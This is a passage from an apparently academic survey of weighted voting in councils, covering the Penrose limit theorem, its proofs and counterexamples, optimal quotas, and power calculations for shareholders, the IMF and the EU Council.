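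With the uniform distributions in the simulations, this holds as long as the ratio of the two standard deviations is at most one half, apart from small sampling variation. The best a should therefore still be near one half at that ratio, where the correlation between the ideal points of two people from the same constituency is 0.2. At a ratio of 8, the correlation is 0.985, and the best a in the simulations was 0.95 to 0.97.

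Even then the exponent is not quite one. The shifts range over a length of 8 and each constituency's ideal points cover a length of 1, so about three of the 25 constituencies overlap at any point on the scale. The population median depends on all of them, but the council has to choose one delegate's position.

Maaser and Napel also varied the ratio of differences between countries to differences within them, using the populations of the 27 EU members, and found that nearly linear weights quickly become best as the ratio rises. They counted populations in thousands to keep the calculation manageable, so each simulated voter represents a thousand citizens who always agree. But they tested ratios up to 15, and the shift to nearly linear weights occurs where differences between countries are at least as large as those within them. A designer who believes that Germans disagree with one another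 much more than the average German disagrees with the average Italian therefore can't use this result to justify linear weights, even if the correlation within countries is large enough to justify them when the goal is equal influence.

### Doubts about the pattern and limits of the search

Maaser and Napel say that their results broadly support the earlier findings for yes-or-no votes, but they think the quadratic case casts some doubt on the two-way pattern of square root and linear weights. The quadratic result surprised them because their model seems a straightforward extension of the yes-or-no setting. In a yes-or-no vote, a citizen either gets their way or doesn't, so the choice between linear and quadratic loss makes no difference.

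Using total welfare as the aim means adding up utilities, which requires assuming that a given distance from the policy hurts everybody equally. Maaser and Napel defend this assumption as a way of treating citizens as anonymous equals. That argument does not easily settle the shape of the loss function. Whether losses are linear or quadratic can change the recommended weights of Germany and Malta considerably, and they concede that this might weaken the appeal of expected utility as a guide.

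Restricting the search to powers of population matters most in the quadratic case. The optimal weights there are a constant plus a multiple of population, which no exponent *a* can match exactly, and the approximation is worst when constituency sizes vary widely. For yes-or-no votes with correlated constituencies, Kikuchi (2022), in *Welfare ordering of voting weight allocations*, ranks weights of any form in large councils by how closely they align with the populations.

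All the simulations also use a quota of one half. With a higher quota, the council's decision moves away from its weighted median, so it may be unable to match the population median or the mean. Maaser and Napel leave the effect of higher quotas on welfare to later research.

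## The Lindner-Machover limit theorem

Penrose's rule specifies how much power delegates should have, and the linear Shapley rule specifies their Shapley-Shubik index. Kirsch's rule, the second square root rule and the rules for total welfare specify voting weights instead. Weight and power can differ greatly in a small council, but in large councils the two kinds of rule give nearly the same numbers.

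Under the Penrose limit theorem, ratios of voting power approach ratios of voting weight when certain conditions hold. Penrose relied on this result in 1952 without proving it, and Lindner and Machover proved two special cases half a century later.

### Penrose's approximation

Penrose (1952), in *On the objective study of crowd behaviour*, gave an approximation for a member's power in a large assembly that decides by simple majority. The Penrose-Banzhaf measure of a member with weight wₐ is

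βₐ ≈ wₐ √(2 / (πΣwₓ²)),

where the sum runs over all members.

The formula comes from the same reasoning as the chance of a tie. Let R be the weight that the other members cast for a proposal minus the weight they cast against it. Each member adds plus or minus their weight, so R has mean zero and variance equal to the sum of their squared weights. Member a is decisive when R lies between −wₐ and wₐ. If the council has many members and none dominates, R is approximately normal, with a density near zero of about 1/√(2πΣwₓ²). Multiplying this density by the length of the interval, 2wₐ, gives the formula. If all n weights are equal, it reduces to √(2/(πn)), the chance of a tie among n independent voters.

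The example union of five constituencies is too small for the formula to work well. With square root weights, the approximation gives the constituency of 4 million a power of 0.215, but its true power is 0.125. A union with two constituencies of each size is a better test. It has 10 delegates and 30 votes, and a proposal needs 16 votes to pass.

| Weight | Exact power, 5 delegates | Penrose's formula | Exact power, 10 delegates | Penrose's formula |
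|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.108 | 0.074 | 0.076 |
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.215 | 0.148 | 0.152 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 0.323 | 0.223 | 0.228 |
| 4 | 0.375 | 0.430 | 0.305 | 0.304 |
| 5 | 0.625 | 0.538 | 0.395 | 0.380 |

With ten delegates, power is in the ratio 1 : 2 : 3 : 4.1 : 5.3, which is already close to what Penrose's rule requires. Power converges to the ratio of the weights more slowly when the weights are linear. With weights of 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25, the power of the ten delegates is in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4 : 7.2 : 12, still far from the ratio of the weights.

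Another way to write the formula is

βₐ ≈ 0.8 × (a's share of the weight) × √L, with L = (Σwₓ)²/Σwₓ².

L is the number of equally large members that would give the same concentration of weight. Political scientists use it to count the "effective number" of parties in a parliament. L is 4.1 for the example union with square root weights and 8.2 for the doubled one. Kurz (2018), in *Approximating power by weights*, shows that L grows without limit exactly when the largest member's share of the weight shrinks to zero.

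Lindner and Machover propose a slight correction to Penrose's formula, leaving member a's own weight out of the sum of squares because a does not contribute to R. They test it on the US Electoral College, using the vote allocation that followed the 1970 census. California, with 45 of the 538 votes, had an exact power of 0.379. The corrected formula gives 0.404 and Penrose's original gives 0.360, so the two are about equally far off. Both treat the normal density as constant between −45 and 45, which is a poor assumption when the standard deviation of R is 89. The area under the normal curve over that interval gives 0.387. For a state with three votes, both formulas give 0.0240 and the exact value is 0.0234.

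### A growing chain of councils

Dividing the formula for one member by the formula for another cancels the square root, which leaves

βₐ/β_b ≈ wₐ/w_b.

A proof has to control the relative error of the approximation. Each member's power tends to zero as the council grows, so an error that also tends to zero could still be as large as the power itself.

Lindner and Machover make the claim precise with an infinite chain of councils. Each council adds at least one member to the one before. Members keep their weights, and the quota remains a fixed share q of the total weight. The limit theorem holds for a chain and a measure of power if, for every pair of members, the ratio of their power converges to the ratio of their weights. The Banzhaf index gives the same ratios as the Penrose-Banzhaf measure, so any such result holds for both.

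The chain is a mathematical device and does not describe how real unions enlarge. A limit theorem supports using weight in place of voting power in a single large council, but it does not by itself show how large the council must be for this to be accurate.

### A ratio that never settles

Penrose assumed only that the council is large and that each member's weight is small compared with the total. Lindner and Machover show that this is not enough. In their counterexample, the council has one light member and n heavy members of equal weight, and a proposal needs half of the total weight to pass. A version of this example came up earlier for choices along a scale.

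Suppose the light member has one vote and the others have two each. With 100 heavy members, the total is 201 votes and a proposal needs 101. If the heavy members split 50 to 50, the light member decides. With 101 heavy members, the total is 203 and a proposal needs 102, the votes of 51 heavy members. One side always has at least 51 of them, so the light member's vote never changes the outcome.

| Heavy members | Light member's power | Each heavy member's power | Ratio |
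|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.375 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.080 | 0.080 | 1 |
| 101 | 0 | 0.080 | 0 |

The ratio of powers alternates between 1 and 0 forever, although the ratio of weights is always one half. The light member's weight makes no difference as long as it is positive and below that of the others, so 0.01 votes and 1.99 votes give it exactly the same power. The Shapley-Shubik index alternates in the same way, because the same coalitions win.

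### The Shapley-Shubik index at any quota

Suppose each delegate is a segment whose length is its share of the weight. The segments lie end to end from 0 to 1, in the random order of joining that defines the Shapley-Shubik index. A delegate's index is the probability that its segment covers the quota q.

If the quota were equally likely to fall anywhere on the line, a delegate would be decisive with a probability equal to the length of its segment. A delegate's index, averaged over all quotas, is therefore exactly its share of the weight, however small the council. In the example union with linear weights, the smallest constituency has an index of zero when a proposal needs 28 of the 55 votes, but its average index over all quotas from 1 to 55 votes is 1/55.

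Near the ends of the line, the index at a particular quota is not close to this average. If the quota is barely above zero, whoever joins first is decisive, and under unanimity whoever joins last is, so all delegates have the same index regardless of weight. Further from the ends, the position of a delegate's segment depends on the order of many earlier delegates, and the segment is about equally likely to cover any given point.

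Neyman (1982), in *Renewal Theory For Sampling Without Replacement*, proved this. Let φₓ be delegate x's Shapley-Shubik index, wₓ its share of the weight and ρ the largest share in the council. For any tolerance ε there are constants δ and K, which do not depend on the council, such that

Σ|φₓ − wₓ| < ε whenever ρ < δ and Kρ < q < 1 − Kρ.

If every delegate's share is small and the quota is many such shares away from 0 and 1, the differences between index and weight are small even when added up over the whole council. Renewal theory studies questions such as which of a series of light bulbs is burning at a given moment, which is more often a long-lived one. Here the delegates' segments correspond to the bulbs' lifetimes, and the sampling is without replacement because each delegate joins only once.

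Neyman used the renewal theorem to solve a different problem, the Shapley value of games with a continuum of players, in *Singular Games Have Asymptotic Values* (1981). He recounts in *Weighted Majority Games Have Asymptotic Value* (1988) that Shapley and others had found the limiting values of a few large players among many tiny ones around 1960. The limiting values of the tiny players were harder to find, and remained unknown for many years even for games with no large players.

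Neyman's result limits the total difference between index and weight, while the limit theorem concerns the ratio of the indices for each pair of members. In the counterexample with 100 heavy members, the light member has 0.50% of the weight and an index of 0.99%. The differences for all 101 members add up to less than one percentage point, which is consistent with Neyman's theorem, even though the light member's index is almost twice its share of the weight.

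Lindner and Machover therefore add a condition about replicas, which are members with the same weight. Their theorem for the Shapley-Shubik index covers any quota strictly between 0 and 1 and requires that:

- the largest member's share of the weight tends to zero as the council grows
- each member and its replicas together always keep at least some fixed share of the weight, once the council is large enough.

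The proof takes only a few lines. By Neyman's theorem, the sum of |φₓ − wₓ| over the whole council tends to zero, so its part over a's replicas does too. All replicas have the same weight and therefore the same index, so this part equals

|φₐ/wₐ − 1| × (share of the weight that a and its replicas hold).

The second factor never falls below a fixed positive number, so the first must tend to zero. Every member's index therefore approaches its share of the weight, and the ratio of any two members' indices approaches the ratio of their weights.

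The same product bounds the error in a particular council. If the differences between index and weight add up to 2 percentage points and a's group has 20% of the weight, a's index is within 10% of its weight share. If the group has only 1% of the weight, the bound is too loose to be useful, since a's index could be anywhere from zero to three times its weight share.

No two countries have exactly the same population, so the replica condition, read literally, excludes the unions for which people have proposed square root and linear weights. But the condition is far from necessary. Lindner and Machover include a benchmark rule that Felsenthal and Machover had designed for an EU of 27 members. Its quota is 60%, and its weights, which are all different, closely follow the square roots of the populations. Each member's Shapley-Shubik index is still within 5% of its share of the weight, and its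 Banzhaf index is within 1%.

### The Penrose-Banzhaf measure at a quota of one half

Lindner and Machover use the central limit theorem because Neyman's theorem does not apply to the Penrose-Banzhaf measure. Let S be the total weight of the yes votes among all members except a, and let σ be its standard deviation. The mean of S is half of the others' total weight. With a quota of one half, member a is decisive when S falls short of half the council's total weight by no more than a's own weight, wₐ. These values of S form an interval of length wₐ centred on the mean.

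If all weights are whole numbers, the interval contains exactly wₐ whole numbers, because it includes only one of its end points. The power of a is the sum of the probabilities that S equals each of these numbers. If all whole numbers near the mean are about equally likely, a member with three times the weight has about three times the power, because its sum has three times as many terms.

The ordinary central limit theorem cannot establish this equality. It gives the probability of intervals that widen in proportion to σ, whereas the interval here keeps its length wₐ while σ grows without limit. The proof needs a local central limit theorem, which gives the probability of individual values. Under its conditions, the probability that S equals a whole number near its mean approaches the normal density, 1/(σ√(2π)). Member a's power is then

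βₐ ≈ wₐ/(σ√(2π)).

Since 4σ² is the sum of the others' squared weights, this is Penrose's formula with the correction. The standard deviation σ differs slightly between members because each calculation leaves out a different member, but the difference becomes negligible as the council grows, so the ratio of two members' powers converges to the ratio of their weights.

Lindner and Machover rely on a version of the local theorem from a textbook by the probabilist Valentin Petrov. It leads to these conditions:

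- the quota is one half
- only finitely many different weights occur, all of them positive whole numbers
- the weights that occur infinitely often have no common divisor greater than 1.

The last condition excludes the counterexample, where only the weight of two votes occurs infinitely often. The heavy members' yes votes add up to an even number, so odd totals are impossible and even totals are twice as likely as the normal density would indicate. A heavy member's interval covers two neighbouring whole numbers, one of which is always even, so its power is steady. The light member's interval covers only one whole number, which is even for 100 heavy members and odd for 101.

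Adding a second light member restores convergence, because that member's vote makes the other members' total equally likely to be odd or even from the first light member's position. With 100 heavy and two light members, a heavy member is decisive on 8.0% of proposals and a light member on 4.0%, exactly half as many. With 101 heavy members, the ratio is 0.498. The theorem does not cover this chain, because only two members have a weight of one vote. As with replicas, the theorem's conditions are sufficient for convergence but not necessary.

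The two theorems differ as follows.

| | Shapley-Shubik index | Penrose-Banzhaf measure |
|---|---|---|
| Quota | any fixed share between 0 and 1 | one half |
| Weights | any positive numbers, each a vanishing share of the total | finitely many different whole numbers |
| Repetition | each member's group of replicas keeps a fixed share of the weight | recurring weights have no common divisor above 1 |
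| Main tool | Neyman's renewal theorem | local central limit theorem |

### A conjecture about random councils

Lindner and Machover consider their counterexample contrived and conjecture that the limit theorem holds "almost always". To make this precise, they propose choosing a chain at random. The quota is equally likely to be any share between 0 and 1, and each new member's weight comes independently from a fixed distribution. For example, the weight could be the whole number k with probability 2⁻ᵏ, or a positive real number with a bell-shaped density. They conjecture that convergence then has probability 1 for both measures of power.

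For whole-number weights and the Shapley-Shubik index, the conjecture follows from their own theorem. If each member's weight is k with probability 2⁻ᵏ, the average weight is 2. By the law of large numbers, as the council grows, members with one vote come to hold about 25% of the total weight, as do members with two votes, while those with ten votes hold about 0.5%. Members of each weight therefore keep a positive combined share of the total, while the largest share held by a single member still tends to zero. The probability that all members but one have two votes is zero.

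With real-valued weights, the total difference between index and weight would still tend to zero by Neyman's theorem. But no two members would ever have exactly the same weight, so the step from the total to each member would need another argument.

The Penrose-Banzhaf part of the conjecture looks too strong. A random quota is exactly one half with probability zero, so the theorem for that measure covers none of the chains in question. In *A note on limit results for the Penrose-Banzhaf index*, Kurz (2018) shows that in councils with equally many members of weight 1 and weight 2, the ratio of a weight-2 member's power to a weight-1 member's does not converge to 2 at any quota other than one half.

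### Abstention

In many assemblies, an abstention helps neither side, but in the EU Council it usually has the effect of a no. *A Special Case of Penrose's Limit Theorem When Abstention Is Allowed* (Lindner, 2008) extends the limit theorem for the Penrose-Banzhaf measure to weighted votes in which a proposal passes if it gets at least half of the weight cast.

The extension requires an assumption about how often members abstain. Felsenthal and Machover give yes, no and abstention a probability of one third each. Matthew Braham and Frank Steffen argue that members first decide whether to take part and then how to vote, which suggests a probability of one half for abstaining. Lindner covers both cases by letting members abstain with probability t and vote yes or no with probability (1 − t)/2 each. The definition of a decisive vote stays the same.

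The proof is nearly the same. Member a is again decisive when R, the others' yes weight minus their no weight, lies between −wₐ and wₐ. Each of the others now adds nothing with probability t, which reduces the variance of R by the factor 1 − t. Abstentions also allow R to take values in between the old ones, so the interval contains twice as many possible values, each about half as likely. Penrose's formula becomes

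βₐ ≈ wₐ √(2 / ((1 − t)πΣwₓ²)).

Abstention by others multiplies every member's power by the same factor, which is 1.22 for t = 1/3 and 1.41 for t = 1/2. The factor cancels in the ratios, so the limit theorem holds for every t between 0 and 1 under the same conditions on the weights.

Abstention also changes the counterexample. The light member is now decisive whenever the heavy members who vote are evenly split, which can happen whether n is odd or even, so the alternation disappears. In the limit, however, the light member has half the power of a heavy one whatever its weight, so power is proportional to weight only if the light member has exactly half as many votes as a heavy one.

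Lindner illustrates the result with the Electoral College after the 2000 census, when California had 55 votes, or 10.2% of the total. Its Banzhaf index was 11.4% without abstention, 11.0% with t = 1/3 and 10.7% with t = 1/2. The differences between index and weight, summed over all 51 members, were 2.6, 1.8 and 1.1 percentage points respectively. She reports that power and weight begin to agree at around 15 members if the weights are not too unequal, and that it takes more members when the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest is higher.

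### From rules for power to rules for weights

A designer who accepts a rule for power can use the limit theorem to turn it into a rule for weights. If the council is large, the weights can simply be proportional to the power that the rule prescribes. In a council of independent delegates, the rules for power from the earlier sections become:

| Aim and assumption | Prescribed power | Weights in a large council |
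|---|---|---|
| Equal influence on a yes-or-no vote, independent voters | Penrose-Banzhaf measure proportional to √n | proportional to √n |
| Equal influence on a yes-or-no vote, equally strong shared moods | Penrose-Banzhaf measure proportional to n | proportional to n |
| Equal influence on a choice along a scale, common shocks | Shapley-Shubik index proportional to n | proportional to n |
| Equal welfare, unanimous constituencies | equal Penrose-Banzhaf measure | equal |

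Lindner and Machover's theorems support the third row at any fixed quota and the others at a quota of one half. The rules that prescribe weights directly, such as Kirsch's, don't depend on the limit theorem and apply to a council of five as well as one of fifty.

This conversion works only if the council has many members, however large the constituencies are. The formulas for the chance of a tie are accurate for constituencies with many voters, which includes every EU country. But how much power Germany's delegate gets from its weight depends on the number and weights of the other delegates, and there are only 26 of them. The conversion is also less reliable for linear weights than for square root weights, because linear weights are more unequal.

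The theorem applies equally well to square root and linear weights, so it cannot help a designer choose between them. Lindner and Machover warn that the Penrose-Banzhaf and Shapley-Shubik measures differ in meaning, although their similar figures in large councils have encouraged people to treat them as much the same. In a large council, both measures are roughly proportional to √n with square root weights and to n with linear weights. A designer who switches measures but keeps the same target will therefore end up with almost the same weights.

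## When voting power does not follow weight

In the five-constituency example union, neither weighting rule produces the power that equal influence requires. The table converts the earlier counts of decisive cases, out of 16 under simple majority, into shares of power (the Banzhaf index) and compares them with the targets, which are proportional to √n for independent voters and to n for an equally strong shared mood.

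| Population (millions) | Decisive cases, square root weights | Share of power | Target | Decisive cases, linear weights | Share of power | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 10 | 38.5% | 33.3% | 12 | 50.0% | 45.5% |
| 16 | 6 | 23.1% | 26.7% | 4 | 16.7% | 29.1% |
| 9 | 6 | 23.1% | 20.0% | 4 | 16.7% | 16.4% |
| 4 | 2 | 7.7% | 13.3% | 4 | 16.7% | 7.3% |
| 1 | 2 | 7.7% | 6.7% | 0 | 0% | 1.8% |

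Voting power differs from its target by a total of 18 percentage points under square root weights and 28 under linear weights. With so few delegates, different weights can produce the same decisions. The square root weights of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 lead to the same decisions as weights of 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1, so the constituencies of 16 and 9 million have equal power, as do those of 4 and 1 million. The linear weights lead to the same decisions as weights of 2, 1, 1, 1 and 0. The largest constituency wins with any one of the middle three, which can beat it only if all three vote together, and the smallest constituency's vote never affects the outcome.

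Gaps between voting power and weight shrink in large councils under the conditions of the limit theorem. Their size in a particular council depends on its quota and on how concentrated its weights are. The number of members matters mainly because a larger council can have less concentrated weights.

### The quota

*L S Penrose's limit theorem: tests by simulation* (Chang, Chua and Machover, 2006) tests Lindner and Machover's conjecture about random councils. Its simulations support the conjecture for the Shapley-Shubik index at every quota below 100%, but for the Penrose-Banzhaf measure only at 50%. *Cases where the Penrose limit theorem does not hold* (Lindner and Owen, 2007) proves that one of the exceptions found in those simulations is real and gives further counterexamples at quotas other than 50%.

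The two measures behave differently because they rest on different assumptions about how the other members vote. If the quota is 75%, yes votes under Penrose's assumption cluster around half of the total weight, so they rarely come near the quota. The Shapley-Shubik index averages over all values of a common probability p of voting yes. When p is close to 75%, the yes total is usually near the quota, and these values of p account for nearly all the cases in which a member of a large council is decisive.

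The size of the distortion for the Penrose-Banzhaf measure follows from a short calculation. Near a quota above one half, each additional yes vote makes a total less likely by a roughly constant factor, e^(−θ), where θ is zero at a quota of one half and grows with the quota. A member with w votes is decisive if the others' total is one of the w whole numbers just below the quota. The lowest of these are the likeliest, which helps heavy members. But the others also have to get there without the heavy member's votes, and this costs the heavy member slightly more than it gained. In a large council, power is proportional to

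(e^(θw) − 1) / (e^(θw) + 1).

This is nearly proportional to w when θ is near zero, and close to 1 for everybody when θ is large. In a large council where half the members have one vote and half have two, members with two votes have 1.97 times the power of those with one at a quota of 60%, 1.81 times at 75% and 1.45 times at 90%.

### A quota that brings power into line

In a council of moderate size, a quota somewhat above one half can improve the match between voting power and weight. In *Voting in the European Union*, Życzkowski and Słomczyński (2004) proposed square root weights for the EU Council with a quota of 62%, having found that power is almost exactly proportional to weight near that point. *Penrose voting system and optimal quota* puts the optimal quota at about 61.4% for 27 members. The 2004 proposal became known as the Jagiellonian Compromise, after the two scientists' university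 in Kraków.

Let R again be the other members' yes weight minus their no weight, and let Q be the lead a proposal needs. A member with weight w is decisive if R lies between Q − w and Q + w. If R is approximately normal with density φ, the probability of this is about

2wφ(Q) + w³φ″(Q)/3.

The first term is proportional to weight. The second comes from the curvature of the bell curve, affects mainly the largest members, and vanishes where the curvature changes sign, one standard deviation from the centre. The standard deviation of R also differs a little between members, because each calculation leaves out a different weight. The effect of that difference on φ(Q) disappears at the same point. Since the variance of R is about Σw², the best lead is about √(Σw²). As a share of the total weight, the quota is

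(1 + √(Σw²)/Σw)/2 = (1 + 1/√L)/2,

where L is the effective number of members from the previous section. The best quota approaches one half as L grows. It therefore doesn't conflict with the failure of the limit theorem at a fixed higher quota.

For the 27 EU members, the formula gives a quota of 61.6%. In Grimmett's exact calculation, every member's share of power is within 5% of its share of the weight under simple majority, and within 0.3% at the optimal quota.

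The example union is too small for the formula. With L = 4.1 it recommends 74.7%, or 12 of the 15 votes under square root weights, but 9 votes do better:

| Votes needed | Decisive cases, largest to smallest constituency | Total gap from square root shares |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10, 6, 6, 2, 2 | 18 points |
| 9 | 9, 7, 5, 3, 1 | 8 points |
| 10 | 8, 6, 4, 4, 2 | 10 points |
| 11 | 7, 5, 3, 3, 1 | 12 points |
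| 12 | 5, 5, 3, 1, 1 | 13 points |

In *From a toy model to the double square root voting system*, Słomczyński and Życzkowski (2007) estimated the best quota from the number of members alone, using a simplified council that they could solve exactly.

Grimmett doubts that the gain is worth a special quota. Simple majority is easier to explain, and power is already close to weight under it. Nobody has proved that the normal approximation is accurate enough to single out one quota, and the numerical evidence fits a range of them. He concludes that politicians should choose the quota, informed by theory.

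A higher quota also reduces every member's influence. Germany's delegate is decisive on 36% of proposals under simple majority and on 21% at the optimal quota, and the sum of all members' power falls by 38%. *Square root voting system, optimal threshold and π* (2011) describes the chance of a winning coalition under the compromise as reasonably high. By the normal approximation it is about 16%, because the yes side must lead by one standard deviation. A designer who also wants a small mean majority deficit has a further reason to keep the quota at one half.

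### A few large members among many small ones

Even at a quota of one half, power can differ greatly from weight if one member is much larger than the rest. In the 1960s, Shapley and several co-authors worked out the extreme case, which they called "oceanic games". In these games, a few members keep a fixed share of the weight while the rest is split among more and more, smaller and smaller members.

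Suppose one large member holds a share w of the weight and many small members hold the rest. If members join a coalition in random order, the fraction t of small members that join before the large one is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The large member is decisive if their combined share, t(1 − w), is between q − w and q, where q is the quota. For any quota between w and 1 − w, this happens over an interval of t of length w/(1 − w), which is therefore the large member's Shapley-Shubik index. A member with 10% of the weight has an index of 11%, one with 20% has 25%, and one with 40% has 67%.

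The Penrose-Banzhaf measure favours the large member far more. Small members who vote independently split almost evenly, so the large member nearly always settles the matter. Petróczy (2026), in *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system*, calculated the indices of a member with 20% of the weight under simple majority:

| Number of equal small members | Banzhaf index of the large member | Shapley-Shubik index |
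|---|---|---|
| 50 | 47.7% | 25.5% |
| 100 | 74.4% | 24.8% |
| 200 | 97.7% | 24.9% |
| 300 | 99.9% | 24.9% |

The votes of independent small members largely cancel, as individual votes do within a constituency. With n such members, the margin is typically about √n, so a bloc several times that size decides almost every outcome, even if it is a small part of the total.

*Power Indices in Large Voting Bodies* (Leech 2010) shows that such voting bodies are common among shareholders. Leech computed both indices for two companies on the London Stock Exchange. He assumed that the shareholders he could not observe had holdings as large as the data allowed, which gave 78 voters in one company and 176 in the other.

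| Company and shareholder | Share of votes | Banzhaf index | Shapley-Shubik index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conder Group, largest | 35.3% | 92.2% | 50.5% |
| Conder Group, second | 12.5% | 0.3% | 8.9% |
| Aurora, largest | 2.9% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| Aurora, second | 2.8% | 2.9% | 2.9% |

The two companies differ much more in how concentrated their shares are than in how many shareholders they have. By the measure L, Conder's 78 shareholders are equivalent to fewer than seven equal ones. Lindner regards the known counterexamples to the limit theorem as contrived, but companies with one dominant shareholder are ordinary.

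Leech therefore restates the theorem in terms of concentration. The ratio of two members' power approaches the ratio of their weights as L grows without limit, for both indices and at any quota. This claim, which also appears in the version published in 2011, explains why power roughly follows weight in the Electoral College and the EU Council but not in Conder Group.

The restatement does not hold in general. In the previous section's alternating example, which has one light member and many equal heavy ones, L grows without limit but the ratio of power does not converge. For the Penrose-Banzhaf measure, councils whose members have one or two votes are counterexamples at every quota except one half.

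Kurz gives examples where power does not follow weight at a quota of one half either. In one, a single member has 242 votes and 2,662 others have one each. The large member has 8.3% of the weight and more than 99.9% of the power by the Banzhaf index. In another, 23 members have 242 votes each and 2,662 have one. L is 50, so the weights are well spread by Leech's criterion. But because the number of large members is odd, one side always leads by at least 242 of their votes, and the small members' margin, typically about 50 votes, almost never overturns that lead. The small members together hold about a third of the weight but less than 0.01% of the power.

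Leech's proof replaces the actual members with L equal ones that have the same mean and variance, and treats their total as normally distributed. This ignores how the individual weights add up, which all these examples depend on. If L is small, power will probably not follow weight, but a large L doesn't guarantee that it will.

### Error bounds

Neyman's theorem gives no usable constants, so it cannot show how far power is from weight in a given council. In *Approximating power by weights*, Kurz looks for bounds of the form

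total difference ≤ cΔ / min(q, 1 − q),

where Δ is the largest member's share of the weight, q is the quota and c is a constant that depends on the measure of power. Kurz and two co-authors had already proved this with c = 2 for the nucleolus, a measure that divides power so that the coalition with the greatest cause for complaint has as little cause as possible. For the Shapley-Shubik index he conjectures c = 5, which holds for all councils of up to nine members if their rules are written with the smallest possible whole-number weights. For the Penrose-Banzhaf measure his own examples rule out any such bound.

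The formula does not include the number of members, and a shareholder example shows why that number can't replace Δ. Suppose three holders have 35%, 34% and 17% of a company, and many small holders share the remaining 14%. Any two of the large holders have a majority together, but none of them has a majority alone, even with the support of all the small holders. Each large holder therefore has a third of the power and the small holders have none, whether there are ten of them or ten thousand. The differences between power and weight add up to about 33 percentage points.

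Kurz proves that for every quota and number of members, there is a council where power and weight differ by at least a third in total, whichever power index is used. Different weights can describe the same voting rules, as 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 3, 2, 2, 1, 1 do in the example union. An index that depends only on the rules gives the same power under both sets of weights, so it cannot match both.

The bounds are loose. In a council with a quota of one half whose largest member has 1% of the weight, the total difference between power and weight is at most 4 points for the nucleolus and, if the conjecture is right, 10 for the Shapley-Shubik index. With square root weights in the EU, Germany has 10% of the weight, which raises these limits to 40 and 100 points. By Grimmett's figures, the actual difference for the Banzhaf index is about 2 points. For councils of a few dozen members, calculating power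 is better than bounding it.

### Finding weights for a given distribution of power

If weights are a poor guide to power, a designer who wants a particular distribution of power has to search for weights that produce it. This is the inverse power index problem. *Evaluation and Improvement of Laruelle-Widgrén Inverse Banzhaf Approximation* (2012) states it for the Banzhaf index as the task of finding the weights and quota that bring the index as close as possible to a target. Even calculating the index for given weights is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every large council.

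Kurz and colleagues illustrate the problem for the linear Shapley rule, under which each delegate's Shapley-Shubik index should match their constituency's share of the population. In their example, four constituencies have 42%, 25%, 24% and 9% of the population, and a proposal needs more than half of the weight to pass.

| Weights | Shapley-Shubik index | Total gap from population shares |
|---|---|---|
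| 42, 25, 24, 9 | 50%, 16.7%, 16.7%, 16.7% | 31 points |
| 40, 25, 25, 10 | 41.7%, 25%, 25%, 8.3% | 2 points |

With population shares as weights, the largest and smallest constituencies together have 51% of the weight, so the smallest can give the largest a majority just as either of the middle two can. If the largest constituency's weight falls by two percentage points and the smallest's rises by one, the pair has exactly half the weight and can no longer pass a proposal. The smallest constituency therefore loses half its power even though its weight has increased.

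Sometimes no set of weights gives members close to the intended share of power. With four members and a simple majority, there are only nine different weighted voting systems, not counting rearrangements of the members. For population shares of 49%, 33%, 9% and 9%, the closest possible index is again 41.7%, 25%, 25% and 8.3%, which is 32 points away in total. More members don't necessarily help. The philosopher Robert Nozick pointed out in 1968 that if an odd number of legislators represent equal groups and one more represents a smaller group, the additional legislator has either the same power as the others or none.

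For fewer than nine members, a computer can check every possible voting rule. Kurz's *On the inverse power index problem* (2012) gives the first exact method other than checking them all. It turns the search into an integer linear program, an optimisation problem with whole-number unknowns. Exact solutions still take a lot of computation for more than ten members. Larger councils need methods that adjust the weights in small steps and keep each improvement. These often work very well, but they can get stuck at weights that no small change improves, even though better ones exist. Nobody has a useful bound on how far the best solution must be from a given target.

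### The IMF's Board of Governors

The International Monetary Fund has 191 members, each with one governor. A member's votes depend mainly on its financial contribution. Most decisions need half of the votes, and some important ones need 85%. Petróczy calculated every member's Banzhaf index at each quota from 50% to 87%.

| Member | Share of votes | Power at a 50% quota | Power at an 85% quota |
|---|---|---|---|
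| United States | 16.5% | 23.3% | 2.9% |
| Japan | 6.1% | 5.5% | 2.9% |
| China | 6.1% | 5.5% | 2.9% |
| Germany | 5.3% | 4.8% | 2.9% |
| India | 2.6% | 2.4% | 2.7% |

At a quota of 50% in the IMF, the United States' share of voting power is 1.4 times its share of the votes, and the other large members have a smaller share of power than of votes. The IMF has seven times as many members as the EU, but its weights are about as concentrated as square root weights would be in the EU. Measured by L, its 191 members are equivalent to about 21 members of equal weight.

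The most important fact about the 85% rule is that only the United States can block a proposal alone, and the index does not reflect this. If members vote by tossing coins, majorities of 85% hardly ever occur. Those that do barely reach the quota, so the proposal would also fail if Japan or Germany voted against it. The index therefore gives both countries the same power as the United States.

In the IMF, power is closest to weight at a quota of 58% or 59%, depending on the measure of distance. At 58% the United States has 16.93% of the power, and no member's share of power differs from its share of votes by more than 3%. The formula (1 + 1/√L)/2 gives 60.9%, which is close for a council with such a dominant member. Petróczy argues that the IMF could adjust the quota more easily than the weights, because the weights depend on economic data and on agreements between governments. But fewer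 proposals would pass, since only 26% of possible combinations of votes would approve one at 58%, compared with about half at 50%.

### The EU Council, now and enlarged

From 1958, Luxembourg had a vote but no voting power in the Council of the EU's predecessor. France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one, and a proposal needed 12 of the 17 to pass. The other five members' votes in favour always added up to an even number, so they could never total exactly 11, and Luxembourg could never supply the twelfth vote.

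*The impact of the European Union's enlargement with the Western Balkans* (Kovács, Petróczy and Pásztor, 2025) calculates power under today's rule, which requires 55% of the members and 65% of the population. The table also includes Grimmett's square root shares, which are based on slightly older population figures.

| Member | Population share | Square root share | Banzhaf index | Shapley-Shubik index |
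|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 18.81% | 9.96% | 12.21% | 18.14% |
| France | 15.18% | 8.98% | 10.08% | 13.60% |
| Poland | 8.20% | 6.78% | 6.21% | 6.64% |
| Romania | 4.25% | 4.89% | 3.94% | 3.81% |
| Czech Republic | 2.41% | 3.55% | 2.97% | 2.47% |
| Slovenia | 0.47% | 1.58% | 1.93% | 1.08% |
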